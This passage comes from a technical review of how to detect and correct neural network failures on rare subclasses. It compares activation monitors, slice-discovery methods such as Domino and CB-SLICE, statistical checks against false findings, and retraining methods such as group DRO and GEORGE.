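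Yahiaoui and colleagues report strong results at separating familiar pictures from out-of-distribution ones. They also suggest that developers may leave misclassified or low-confidence training pictures out of the boxes to reduce noise. That would probably remove a disproportionate number of pictures from rare subclasses and make new members of those subclasses look less familiar. This could help flag them for checking, but it would also cause more false alarms on those the network classifies correctly.

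In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) combine each neuron's output with its influence on the decision, then measure how well the training data cover the resulting states. Their method beat 21 earlier ones at detecting out-of-distribution images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Surprise adequacy

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) wanted to choose test inputs that range from familiar to very unfamiliar. They call the list of neuron values for a picture *x* its activation trace, *a*(*x*), and use two measures of how surprising that trace is.

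The likelihood form estimates how densely training traces surround the new one:

LSA(*x*) = −log[(1/*N*) × Σ *K*(*a*(*x*) − *a*(*xᵢ*))].

The sum covers the *N* training pictures that the network assigns to the class it predicts for *x*. *K* is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that is largest when two traces are identical. Its width, called the bandwidth, determines how far each training picture's influence extends.

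The distance form uses two nearest neighbours:

DSA(*x*) = distance from *x* to *u* / distance from *u* to *v*.

Here *u* is the closest training picture to *x* assigned to the same class as *x*, and *v* is the closest training picture to *u* assigned to any other class. All distances are between activation traces. If *x* is 2 units from *u*, and *u* is 8 units from *v*, the surprise is 2/8, or 0.25. The surprise is higher when *x* is farther from its own class or *u* is closer to another class.

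The two forms of surprise treat rarity differently. In the four-neuron example, a new picture with the rare pattern has the same trace as a training picture, so its distance surprise is zero. Its likelihood surprise is higher than a common picture's by about log 9, or 2.2, because only a ninth as many training pictures share its trace. Likelihood surprise therefore depends on both rarity and novelty, and the bandwidth affects how much each contributes. With a bandwidth of 0.3, the unseen pattern 1111 is 5.6 more surprising than the common pattern. With a bandwidth of 0.5, it is only 2.0 more surprising than the common pattern, and slightly less surprising than the rare one.

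Kim and colleagues found that accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell as they included test pictures that were more surprising. They also tried to detect adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes designed to cause errors. For one type of attack on MNIST, the likelihood form of their surprise measure had an AUC of 0.99 in an earlier layer but 0.38 in the last hidden layer, where the altered pictures were less surprising than ordinary ones. The last hidden layer is therefore not always the best one to monitor.

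### Cost and instability

Both forms of surprise compare each new picture with many training pictures. With 60,000 training pictures and 1,600 neurons, the distance form needs about 96 million subtractions per picture, while the York digit classifier's commonality score needs at most 128 additions.

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, reduced the computing time by up to 97% with more efficient code. When they also kept only a random third of the training pictures, the distance form's AUC for detecting adversarial MNIST pictures fell by less than 0.01. But that test doesn't measure the effect on rare subclasses. A random third would leave about 126 of the 377 triangular fours, and another of their strategies keeps the least surprising pictures first, which would tend to remove rare ones. Weiss and colleagues left tests on heavily unbalanced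 data to future work.

Weiss and colleagues also trained 100 networks with the same design and data. The likelihood form's AUC for detecting adversarial images ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, so its performance depended partly on chance during training. The distance form's AUC varied by only about 0.02. They recommend averaging the likelihood form over several independently trained networks. Nobody has measured how much the commonality score varies between networks trained alike.

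*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compared 39 ways of ordering test inputs to put misclassified ones first. The score is 50% for a random order and approaches 100% when there are few errors and they all come first. The table shows scores averaged over 100 networks. The Mahalanobis form replaces the density estimate with the distance from the class average, adjusted for how the neurons vary together.

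| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Time on MNIST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax confidence | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 1 s |
| Distance surprise | 92.5% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 1,060 s |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 89.9% | 64.3% | 56.1% | 60 s |
| Likelihood surprise | 87.5% | 61.0% | 49.8% | 152 s |

Ranking inputs by softmax confidence found errors sooner than ranking them by any form of surprise, and took about a second. Softmax confidence also did better on corrupted pictures. Methods that count how many neurons a test input activates, or how many exceed their training range, often did little better than random order. These tests didn't include the commonality score, but their results make the lack of a comparison with softmax confidence in the York experiments more serious.

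Ranking test inputs by how likely they are to cause errors is a different task from finding rare kinds of input. Weiss and Tonella also used the methods to choose new training examples. The distance and Mahalanobis forms of surprise clearly beat a score based on softmax outputs on corrupted film reviews, but the softmax score usually did better on images, sometimes by a very small margin. Surprise may therefore still be useful for deciding what to add to a training set. Researchers also still compare new methods against it. *MetaSel* (2025), a method for selecting test inputs, includes all three forms in its comparisons.

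### Counting rare pairs

The rare-pair count of Myllyaho and colleagues lies between counting single neurons and storing whole patterns. It uses rate(*n*, *m*), the share of the training pictures activating neuron *n* that also activate neuron *m*, so the order of the two neurons matters. In the four-neuron example, neuron 3 is active in all 100 pictures and neuron 4 in 10 of them, so rate(3, 4) is 10% and rate(4, 3) is 100%. Neuron 4 is never active together with neuron 1 or neuron 2. With a cutoff of 5%, the unseen pattern 1111 therefore contains four rare pairs, counting each order separately, while the common and rare patterns contain none. If the rare pictures made up only 3% of the class, rate(3, 4) would fall to 3% and their pattern would contain one rare pair, so the count can respond to rarity as well as to new combinations.

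Lowering the cutoff separated errors more clearly on average. In the network trained without ankle boots, misclassified pictures from familiar classes averaged 4% more rare pairs than correctly classified ones at a cutoff of 5%, and twice as many at 0.1%. But most pictures of either kind had no rare pairs at the lower cutoff, so a minority of them produced the difference in averages. Ignoring weak activations changed little.

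Unlike the York method, this method covers the whole network. The number of rates grows with the square of the number of neurons, and building the table means checking every pair of active neurons in every training picture. Even the York digit classifier's penultimate layer would need 16,384 rates instead of 1,280 counts.

### Novel is not the same as rare

The methods differ in what they store and in what kind of unfamiliarity affects them.

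| Method | Stores | Work per picture | Responds to | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonality score | One count per neuron and class | One addition per active neuron | Missing common activations | Errors; suspected rare subclasses |
| On-off patterns | All patterns seen in each class | One step per neuron, using a decision diagram | New combinations | Errors; unusual track scenes |
| Interval boxes | Two limits per neuron and box | Up to two comparisons per neuron and box | Values outside known ranges | Mainly out-of-distribution inputs |
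| Likelihood surprise | Training traces | Grows with the training set | Few training pictures nearby | Errors; altered inputs |
| Distance surprise | Training traces | Grows with the training set | No close neighbour, or another class nearby | Errors; altered inputs |
| Rare pairs | One rate per ordered pair | One check per active pair | Unusual pairs | Errors; a class left out of training |

None of these experiments measured detection on a labelled rare subclass. Good results on out-of-distribution inputs can't substitute for that test, because a class left out of training can produce combinations absent from the stored data, while a rare subclass has already contributed some of its combinations to that data. The likelihood form and the rare-pair count at least take frequency into account, but neither was very good at identifying errors on familiar classes.

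None of these methods can pick out white cats whose activations match those of other cats. *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) avoids this problem by grouping inputs by their own features, without using the network being tested. Its map can show regions with few examples even when the network's activations for those examples resemble those for other inputs, though the network may not make more errors in such regions.

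Researchers could test the activation monitors directly by adapting the York experiment with odd and even digits. They could remove most of the nines from the training data, set every monitor to flag the same share of test pictures, and count how many misclassified nines each one catches. Repeating this for every digit and comparing the monitors with softmax confidence would show whether storing more about the activations helps catch errors on rare subclasses.

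## How can rare subclasses be found without labels for them?

The proposed test with thinned-out nines is possible because every MNIST image has a digit label, but developers looking for white cats have only the label "cat". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subclasses: experts label subclasses in advance, an auditor looks through the network's errors, or an algorithm searches for groups of images with a high error rate. Each needs only the test set, so nobody has to relabel the much larger training set.

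### Labelling in advance and auditing errors

To label subclasses in advance, an expert lists the ones that matter and annotators sort the test images into them. A radiologist did this for the hip fractures. Experts can agree on the definitions before they see any results, and a professional body could publish a standard list for developers to report on. But a subclass that nobody thought of stays hidden. Labelling every combination of disease, patient and image type would take too long, and a new treatment or disease can make the list out of date.

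An auditor can look through the network's mistakes for a recurring kind of image, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. This doesn't require a list of subclasses, and only suspicious subclasses need labels. But the auditor has to notice the pattern, and if a subclass has only three test images, all misclassified, they will be hard to spot among hundreds of other errors. The auditor also has to compare the errors with correct predictions, because a kind of image can recur among the errors just by being common. If 90% of cats are dark, most misclassified cats will probably be dark too.

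An algorithmic search relies less on one person's judgment, but someone still has to look at the groups it finds and decide whether they mean anything. Like the activation monitors, the search also misses a subclass whose features match those of the rest of its class.

### Clustering the network's own features

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried the third route with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into *k* clusters, each gathered around a centre. They clustered the network's features for all the test images of one class, first into two clusters, then three, four and five. For each *k*, they picked the two clusters with the largest difference in error rate, ignoring any cluster with 100 images or fewer. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart.

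| Class | Subclass | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Collapsed lung | With chest drain | 17% | 84% |
| Abnormal limb | With implanted hardware | 29% | 26% |
| Abnormal limb | Degenerative joint disease | 12% | 8% |

The search worked well for the collapsed lungs. Lungs without a drain made up 83% of the high-error cluster but only 20% of the class, so a radiologist looking through that cluster would have had a good chance of noticing that the drains were missing. The search did not separate the subclasses on the limb X-rays. Each subclass made up a similar share of both clusters, even though the network was much worse at recognising degenerative disease than abnormal limbs in general.

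The chest drains may have been an unusually easy case. The network probably used the drain as a cue, which required features that distinguish images with a drain from those without one. Its task did not require features that separate joint disease from other abnormalities. Because of the minimum cluster size, a very rare subclass, such as one with 40 test images, can also only appear as part of a larger cluster.

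### How Domino works

Later methods look for slices, groups of inputs that share some property and that a developer checks for an unusually high error rate. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposes a three-step search that does not use the classifier's internal features.

A separate pretrained model first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For ordinary photographs, this model is CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. CLIP may therefore distinguish white cats from dark ones even if the classifier being examined does not.

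The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups. Each slice *j* has a size, a Gaussian cloud of embeddings, and its own frequencies of true labels and predicted labels. An optimisation procedure adjusts all of these to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*j*) × P(*zᵢ* | *j*) × [P(*yᵢ* | *j*) × P(*ŷᵢ* | *j*)]^γ,

where *zᵢ* is the embedding of image *i*, *yᵢ* its true label and *ŷᵢ* the classifier's prediction. The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding.

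Suppose slices A and B are equally large and have the same mix of true labels, and an image's embedding is twice as probable under A as under B. The classifier predicted "dog" for this image, as it did for 20% of the images in A and 80% of those in B. With γ = 0, only the embedding counts, so the image belongs to A with probability 2/3. With γ = 1, the comparison is 2 × 0.2 against 0.8, so it belongs to B with probability 2/3. With γ = 10, it almost certainly belongs to B. A low γ groups images that look alike, while a high γ groups images that the classifier handled the same way, such as cats it mistook for dogs.

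The third step describes each slice in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, which leaves whatever distinguishes the slice from that class. It then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches this difference.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained network and one or more known slices on which the network did badly. Domino found the known slices in 36% of these combinations, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Only 202 of the combinations involved rare slices, in which a subclass made up between 1% and 10% of its class. In the others, the network had learned a misleading cue or the slice had many wrong labels. For rare slices in ordinary photographs, the correct name came first in Domino's list of phrases 35% of the time and in the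 top ten 57% of the time. The researchers warn that such a tool can give developers a false sense of security, which is a reasonable worry given how many known slices Domino missed.

The tests also compared CLIP's embeddings with the classifier's own final-layer activations. The measure was precision-at-10, the share of the ten images most strongly assigned to a slice that belong to the known slice. On ordinary photographs, the activations scored nearly 15 points lower. The difference was much smaller when the network had learned a misleading cue, probably because its activations then record that cue. On chest X-rays, the activations did worst of all the embeddings on rare slices but were competitive on slices caused by misleading cues. This fits the k-means results and is a reason to doubt that the commonality score, or any other method that uses only the classifier's activations, will find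 most rare subclasses.

### Searching without class labels

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, removed the true labels from Domino's formula so the method can also sort unlabelled images after deployment. They fitted the modified method on validation images and used it to divide separate test images into 15 subgroups. They needed true labels only to measure accuracy within each subgroup.

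They first tested it on chest X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks: vertical bright lines and a hospital tag. Each mark appeared more often on X-rays with the disease, so the network learned to rely on both. An analyst who knew only about the lines would have missed the larger accuracy gaps caused by the tag. The subgroups revealed those gaps without labels for either mark.

In unaltered chest X-rays, the search found subgroups with less than 60% accuracy, while most subgroups were near 90%. In skin lesion images, it found a subgroup of 738 images with 5% accuracy. Dividing the images by recorded attributes, such as sex and age, revealed smaller accuracy gaps in both collections.

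The search method and the rarity of malignant lesions help explain the 5% accuracy. Only 17 of the 738 lesions were malignant, so at least 684 of the roughly 701 errors must have been benign lesions that the model called malignant. The search used the model's predictions, with γ set to 50, so it tended to group these positive predictions together. Malignant lesions are very rare in this collection, so most positive predictions will be wrong unless the model has a very low false-positive rate. The subgroup may share a visual feature that misleads the model, but low accuracy alone doesn't show that.

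In the 2026 follow-up by Bissoto and colleagues, the share of X-rays showing an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across the discovered subgroups, and this variation alone can change accuracy. Accuracy differed significantly from that of the remaining images in 11 of the 15 subgroups, but AUC, which doesn't depend on how common the condition is, differed significantly in only one, where the model had called nearly every X-ray positive. The more striking gaps in sensitivity are partly a result of the method, since grouping images by prediction puts many of the missed cases together.

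The recorded attributes did not explain every difference in accuracy. Two subgroups had similar attributes and consisted mostly of side-view X-rays, but accuracy was 91% on one and 85% on the other. The team suggests having clinicians examine such subgroups, so the algorithmic search still ends with people inspecting images, as in an error audit, but with far fewer images to inspect.

### Methods from 2026

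In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) objected that Domino's descriptions come from a separate model and may have little to do with why the classifier failed. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then decide the class from those concepts alone. It identifies the concepts that most affect the network's decisions on misclassified images, clusters those images by their predicted concepts, and names the concepts that best distinguish each cluster.

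They tested it on four datasets with known slices. The table shows results for jointly trained concept models. Purity here is the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the known slice.

| Dataset | Precision-at-10: CB-SLICE | Precision-at-10: Domino | Purity: CB-SLICE | Purity: Domino |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| CelebA faces | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
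| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Sums of two digits | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The digit task comes closest to testing rare subclasses, because one known slice consisted of pairs of twos, which the researchers had made scarce. The other consisted of pairs of ones without the red colouring that 90% of such pairs had. However, the concepts given to the method included both digits and the colour red, which were what it needed to describe these slices. It could not name white cats, for example, if its concepts did not include fur colour.

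Konforti and colleagues found slices in which the network predicted every important concept correctly and still got the class wrong. They attribute this to combinations of concepts that are rare in training. For example, blond men without a big nose made up about 1.5% of the men in CelebA, while blond women without a big nose made up about 22% of the women. More training images of the rare combination might help with these errors, whereas wrongly predicted concepts point to a problem earlier in the network.

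In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino by adding radiology reports and technical records to the images. To test it on a rare slice, they trained networks to detect enlarged hearts, with side views making up only 2% of the positive examples. Over 100 repetitions, precision-at-10 averaged 0.62 with images alone, 0.70 with images and reports, and 0.74 with all three. Technical records alone scored 0.91, but they state the direction of the X-ray and so directly identify the side views.

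*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method for hospitals that don't record attributes such as age group and image quality. CAPRA estimates these attributes from the image itself, then corrects the estimates using a small set of images with recorded attributes. On eye photographs, recording the attributes for 2% to 5% of the data gave most of the benefit. CAPRA's groups matched the recorded attribute most closely tied to errors for 83% of the images, compared with 38% for groups based on image features alone. The method is closer to labelling in advance than to an open search, because someone has to choose the attributes first.

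### Scoring a search when nobody knows the answer

Planted slices give a clear score, but they show only that a method can find the kinds of slice its designers thought of. Konforti and colleagues also found slices that matched none of the planted ones, including one in which the network repeatedly misclassified 3s as 2s. They could judge these only by looking at examples.

For real data, Bissoto and colleagues proposed measuring the gap between the best and worst subgroup, along with purity, which they define as the extent to which each subgroup consists of images with one known attribute. They treat a larger gap as better, provided purity stays high. Li and colleagues also report a gap between groups, but mark a smaller one as better. Either reading can mislead when the gap is used alone, because putting every error in one group and every correct prediction in another produces the largest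 possible gap without revealing anything, and dividing the images at random produces a small one. Purity is higher for groups that match attributes someone has already recorded, so a newly discovered subclass may score badly.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) also found that users shown the same slice formed different hypotheses about what its images had in common. Ten misclassified white cats on sofas could suggest a problem with white cats, with sofas or with pale backgrounds. The experiments also showed that a description can fit most images in a slice even though the model does not do badly on the full set of images that fit the description. The developer therefore has to collect other images that fit the description and measure the error rate on those.

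### Slices that look bad by chance

A search can also report a problem that doesn't exist. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of image, and a developer checks 100 slices of 30 images each. A slice will contain three errors on average, but each slice has about a 2.6% chance of containing seven or more, which means an accuracy of 77% or less. The developer should therefore expect two or three such slices, and the chance of at least one is about 93%. A search that uses the true labels and predictions can make this worse by grouping unrelated errors into one slice.

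Confidence intervals alone don't solve the problem, because they are valid for a slice chosen in advance but not for the worst of 100. For 23 correct predictions out of 30, the usual 95% interval runs from about 59% to 88%, which excludes the true accuracy of 90%. Intervals can also be unreliable when a slice is small. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that reliable intervals need from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and other details of the study.

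The simplest protection against false findings is to retest suspicious slices on new images. In the example, each false slice has a 2.6% chance of doing equally badly on another 30 images, so a false finding would pass this check in about one search out of 15. Bissoto and colleagues had some of this protection because they formed the subgroups on validation images and measured accuracy on test images. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding subgroups with unusual performance, also searches one part of the data and tests the results on another. It compares each subgroup with 1,000 random sets of the same size and class balance, so a subgroup doesn't stand out merely because it contains more sick patients. In a skin-lesion example in *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), for instance, accuracy differed significantly between patient groups, apparently because malignant lesions were more common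 in some of them, while AUC did not differ significantly.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) showed how much a finding can shrink on new data. They looked for properties of questions that were associated with a language model's errors, comparing error rates on questions with and without each property. To see what differences chance could produce, they shuffled each property's yes-or-no values across the questions and repeated the comparison. In one analysis, error rates differed by at least 10 percentage points for 20 of 34 properties, but only one difference exceeded the threshold set by the shuffled data. That difference fell from 36 points to 5 on held-out questions.

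Developers can also correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm probability by that number. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 100 slices at no more than 5%, developers test each slice at 0.05%. In the example, this means flagging a slice only if it has at least ten errors in 30 images, instead of seven. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported to a chosen level *q*. It uses each slice's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the slice were no different from the rest. The procedure sorts the *L* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *r* at which the p-value is at most *q* × *r*/*L*, and reports the first *r* slices. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues for this kind of limit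 when flagging groups, because a false flag does less harm than a false assurance that a model works for everyone.

Both corrections require the developer to know how many slices were tested. A search that keeps generating new slices can instead use alpha-investing, as *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) does. The search starts with an allowance for false alarms, which shrinks with each test and grows with each discovery.

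Some benchmarks don't measure how often a method reports false patterns. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for systems that locate objects in images, using slices defined by experts and 1,500 hours of annotation. They replaced the system's predictions with the correct answers everywhere outside those slices, so the benchmark contains no scattered errors that a method could mistake for a pattern. On this benchmark, their method did better than earlier ones, with a precision-at-10 of 0.73 against 0.63.

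### Subclasses with too few test images

These safeguards make rare subclasses harder to find. If a model's true accuracy on a subclass with 30 test images is only 70%, a developer using the Bonferroni correction for 100 slices would detect the problem about 41% of the time. With ten test images, the chance falls to about 5%. Holding back half the images for confirmation reduces the chance further. In simulations by Repantis and colleagues, with 80 questions for the search and 80 for confirmation, their procedure confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 9% of the time. The affected group made up about half the questions, so a rare group would usually be even harder to confirm.

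Many search methods also favour large groups. The smallest of the 15 subgroups in the 2026 chest X-ray study had 223 images, about 1% of the test set. CAPRA leaves out groups below a minimum size when it looks for the worst one. CB-SLICE multiplies a slice's priority by 1 − exp(−*N*/τ), where *N* is roughly the number of images in the slice and τ is a setting, so a slice with *N* equal to a tenth of τ keeps less than 10% of its priority. These choices reduce false findings, but they lower the ranking of rare subclasses or exclude them.

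Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty with their mixture model, which tends to favour larger clusters. They made sure that 60 of their 300 test images (20%) came from the group on which the network did badly. In the rare-slice test, that group made up only 2% of the positive training examples, so a test set with the same proportions would have contained fewer than six such images. Their results for rare slices are therefore much better than a developer with an ordinary test set could expect. In the experiment with wrong labels, raising the group's share of the test set from 20% to 30% improved the results for every type of input.

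Inspecting images with low commonality scores avoids part of this problem, because it can suggest a subclass to test even if the network has misclassified none of the images. Testing one suspected subclass is also much easier than testing 100 slices. If the developer collects 30 new images of the subclass and runs a single test at the 5% level, seven errors are enough to conclude that accuracy is below 90%. If the true accuracy is 70%, the chance of reaching that conclusion rises from 41% to 84%. The most useful result of a search for a rare subclass may therefore be a description precise enough for someone to find more examples.

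## Can training make up for a rare subclass?

Once someone can describe a rare subclass, the most direct remedy is to collect more examples of it and retrain the network, as Paterson and Calinescu did with white cats. If new examples are unavailable, developers can give the existing ones more weight in training. If nobody knows what the subclasses are, developers need an algorithm to estimate which training examples belong to the same subclass.

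### Repeating and reweighting examples

Suppose a class has 950 common training examples and 50 rare ones. Developers can balance them by showing the network each rare example 19 times (oversampling), discarding 900 of the common examples (undersampling) or multiplying the loss on each rare example by 19 (reweighting). All three methods require a subclass label for every training example. Developers usually also want subclass labels in a validation set, so that they can choose settings, such as how long to train, based on accuracy on the worst subclass.

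Repeating and reweighting both raise the rare subclass's share of the average loss from 5% to 50%, but neither adds information about the subclass. They also make the result depend heavily on a few pictures. *Representation Matters* analyses weights equal to a group's share of the target population divided by its share of the training data. A subclass that makes up 20% of the target population but 5% of the training data gets a weight of 4. On average, these weights give the correct loss for the target population, but when a weight is large, the loss estimate varies a lot from one training set to another.

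Reweighting has a further problem in deep networks, which often fit every training example. The loss on the rare examples is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 19 changes little. Reweighting therefore works better with regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, for example by stopping training early.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, tried two of these methods on an artificial version of the waterbird task with 9,000 training images. Oversampling the smaller groups until all four were equal in size barely changed worst-subclass accuracy, which went from 37.6% to 36.6%. Undersampling apparently raised it to 83.7%, but the paper gives the same network an average of 77.7% across the four groups, and the average can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy. The two figures may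 have been swapped, but either way undersampling did far better than oversampling.

Undersampling can discard most of the data, though. In the original waterbird collection, the smallest group has 56 images, so cutting all four groups to that size would leave 224 of the 4,795 images.

### Group DRO

Giving every subclass equal weight isn't always right, since a rare subclass may be easy and a common one hard. Group DRO instead looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the worst subclass:

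minimise over θ: max over *c* of [(1/*n*(*c*)) × Σ ℓ(θ; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)],

where the sum covers the *n*(*c*) training examples of subclass *c* and ℓ is the loss on one example. A subclass with 50 examples matters as much here as one with 5,000.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each subclass and adjusts it during training. It multiplies each weight by *e* raised to the power of the step size times the subclass's loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and then updates the network on the weighted loss. Suppose two subclasses have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.27 and 0.73. If the network then improves on the second subclass until its loss is below the first's, the weights start to move back.

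Group DRO needs the same labels as reweighting and has the same problem with networks that fit all the training data, because even the largest subclass loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues stressed regularisation for this reason. Group DRO can also put most of its weight on a subclass that no model could classify well, leaving too little for subclasses where more weight would have helped.

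### Clustering first, then retraining

Sohoni and colleagues designed a method called GEORGE for use when the training set has no subclass labels. It first trains an ordinary network and takes the penultimate-layer features of every training example. It compresses these features to fewer dimensions and uses them to divide each class into clusters. It then trains a new network with group DRO, treating each cluster as a subclass.

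In tests for GEORGE, k-means and similar methods often merged small clusters into larger ones, even when they were well separated. Because rare subclasses tend to be in small clusters, GEORGE divides each class into more clusters than seem necessary, keeps the small ones that are cohesive and discards the rest. Otherwise, group DRO would put much of its weight on spurious clusters made up of a few hard examples. GEORGE sets the number of clusters automatically, using a score based on how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the next one.

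Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a network does much worse on one subclass than on the rest of its class, the network's features must separate the two to some degree, and that a larger gap implies more separation. This is a good argument about new pictures, but GEORGE clusters training pictures. Memorisation can make rare training pictures look typical, so the clustering could miss a rare subclass.

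On four image tasks, GEORGE reduced the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average, while group DRO with the true subclass labels reduced it by 51%. These reductions would lower a 40% error rate to about 31% and 20%, respectively. GEORGE also did not use subclass labels to choose its settings. It picks the version of the network with the best accuracy on the worst validation cluster. Clustering features from a separate pretrained model improved GEORGE's results considerably, and in some cases they nearly matched those of group DRO with true labels.

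### Results on the standard benchmarks

More recent methods often keep the network's features and replace only the output layer. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) trains 15 small classifiers on held-out data. Each one learns a typical point, or prototype, for every class and assigns a picture to the class with the nearest prototype. A penalty pushes prototypes of the same class apart so that different classifiers cover different kinds of example. The method then averages the classifiers' predictions.

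In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a network to perform equally well on two halves of the training data, one whose examples fit their labelled class well and one whose examples fit it poorly. They save several versions of the network during training, then fit a new output layer to each on balanced validation data and keep the version with the highest accuracy on its worst subclass.

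The table gives worst-subclass accuracy on three benchmarks. The CelebA task is to detect blond hair, and blond men are rare in the data. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic online comments, and its groups depend on the identities that the comments mention.

| Method | Subclass labels used to fit the model | Subclass labels used to choose settings | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
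| Standard training | None | No | 77.9% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| XRM with group DRO | None | No | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| Prototype ensemble | None | Unclear | 94.1% | 84.6% | 68.9% |
| Prototype ensemble | Validation set | Yes | 94.1% | 90.3% | 70.8% |
| DFR | Validation set | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| ProME | Validation set | Yes | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Group DRO | Training set | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

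DFR keeps an ordinary network's features and fits a new output layer to balanced held-out data. XRM infers the groups without any subclass labels and passes them to group DRO. It still averages 83.1% over the three benchmarks, compared with 83.4% for group DRO with a label on every training example. Subclass labels therefore seem less necessary than GEORGE's results suggested.

The unlabelled result for prototype ensembles is harder to interpret. To and colleagues describe the subclasses as unknown in both training and validation, but they also report choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. A developer with no group labels might do worse than 94.1% and 84.6%.

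Small differences in the table mean little, because the figures come from different papers with different training procedures. In To and colleagues' baselines, which used no remedy for rare subclasses, stronger image augmentation and longer training raised worst-subclass accuracy from 69.1% to 77.9% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 66.5% on CelebA. ProME's lead on CivilComments is large enough to take more seriously. On Waterbirds, however, most of ProME's benefit seems to come from its new output layer. Four variants of its first stage differed by 12.2 points without the new layer and by only 1.25 with it.

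Most of the large gains are also on benchmarks where a misleading cue, such as the background, compounds the effect of rarity. To and colleagues give CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection, and CivilComments as examples of attribute imbalance, which is closer to the problem of rare subclasses. Compared with their better-trained baseline, the unlabelled ensemble raised worst-subclass accuracy on CheXpert only from 75.6% to 76.8% and slightly lowered it on CivilComments. The gains on Waterbirds are therefore a poor guide to how much the same method would help with white cats.

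### Rare attributes in every class

Benchmarks with four groups also make the problem look simpler than it is. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, point out that within a class, colour, posture, lighting and background each have a few common values and many rare ones. They call the combined problem of rare classes and rare attributes generalised long-tailed classification.

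Their formula for the probability of a class has the same three factors as that of Yang and colleagues, and the factor for attributes is

P(attribute | class, essential features) / P(attribute | essential features).

Suppose the essential feature is feathers, and white feathers occur on 90% of doves and 30% of all feathered animals in the training data. The ratio for a white dove is then 3. If brown feathers occur on 10% of doves and 50% of all feathered animals, the ratio for a brown dove is 0.2. A network that has learned these frequencies is much less likely to classify the brown bird as a dove, although colour has no bearing on whether it is one.

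Balancing each attribute separately would not balance their combinations, and there are too many combinations to balance them all. Tang and colleagues faced this problem even when building a test set from images with recorded attributes, and settled for the subset of each class whose attributes were closest to balanced.

Their training method uses no attribute labels. Instead, it treats low confidence in the correct class as a sign of rare attributes. It builds a second version of the training data in which the 20% of each class with the lowest confidence makes up 80% of the images. The network is then trained to place the centre of each class at the same point in both versions, which discourages features that depend on the attributes. They found that most existing methods for rare classes did poorly on their benchmarks, but that better features helped all the main types of method.

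However, low confidence has other causes, including wrong labels. If 2% of a class is mislabelled and all of those images are in the low-confidence fifth, they make up 8% of the second version.

### Creating new examples

Augmentation creates training examples by altering existing ones. Flipping or recolouring every picture helps in general but doesn't favour a rare subclass, so several methods now choose which examples to alter. *AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) does this for text without using subgroup labels for training or choosing the final model.

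One method groups training texts by meaning and by the classifier's current predictions. In each group, it finds labels that are scarcer than in the whole training set. For example, requests for help might make up 30% of all disaster messages but only 10% of one group. The method picks the highest-loss texts with these labels in the group and has a language model rewrite them with different wording and names. It keeps two or three new versions of each, retrains the classifier and repeats the process with new groups.

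On five text collections, performance on the worst group was 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than with the best competing method. Compared with duplicating the same texts, rewriting them improved performance on the worst group by 1.0 to 2.3 points in four collections and made it slightly worse in the fifth. This is evidence that variety helps more than repetition, although the gains are modest.

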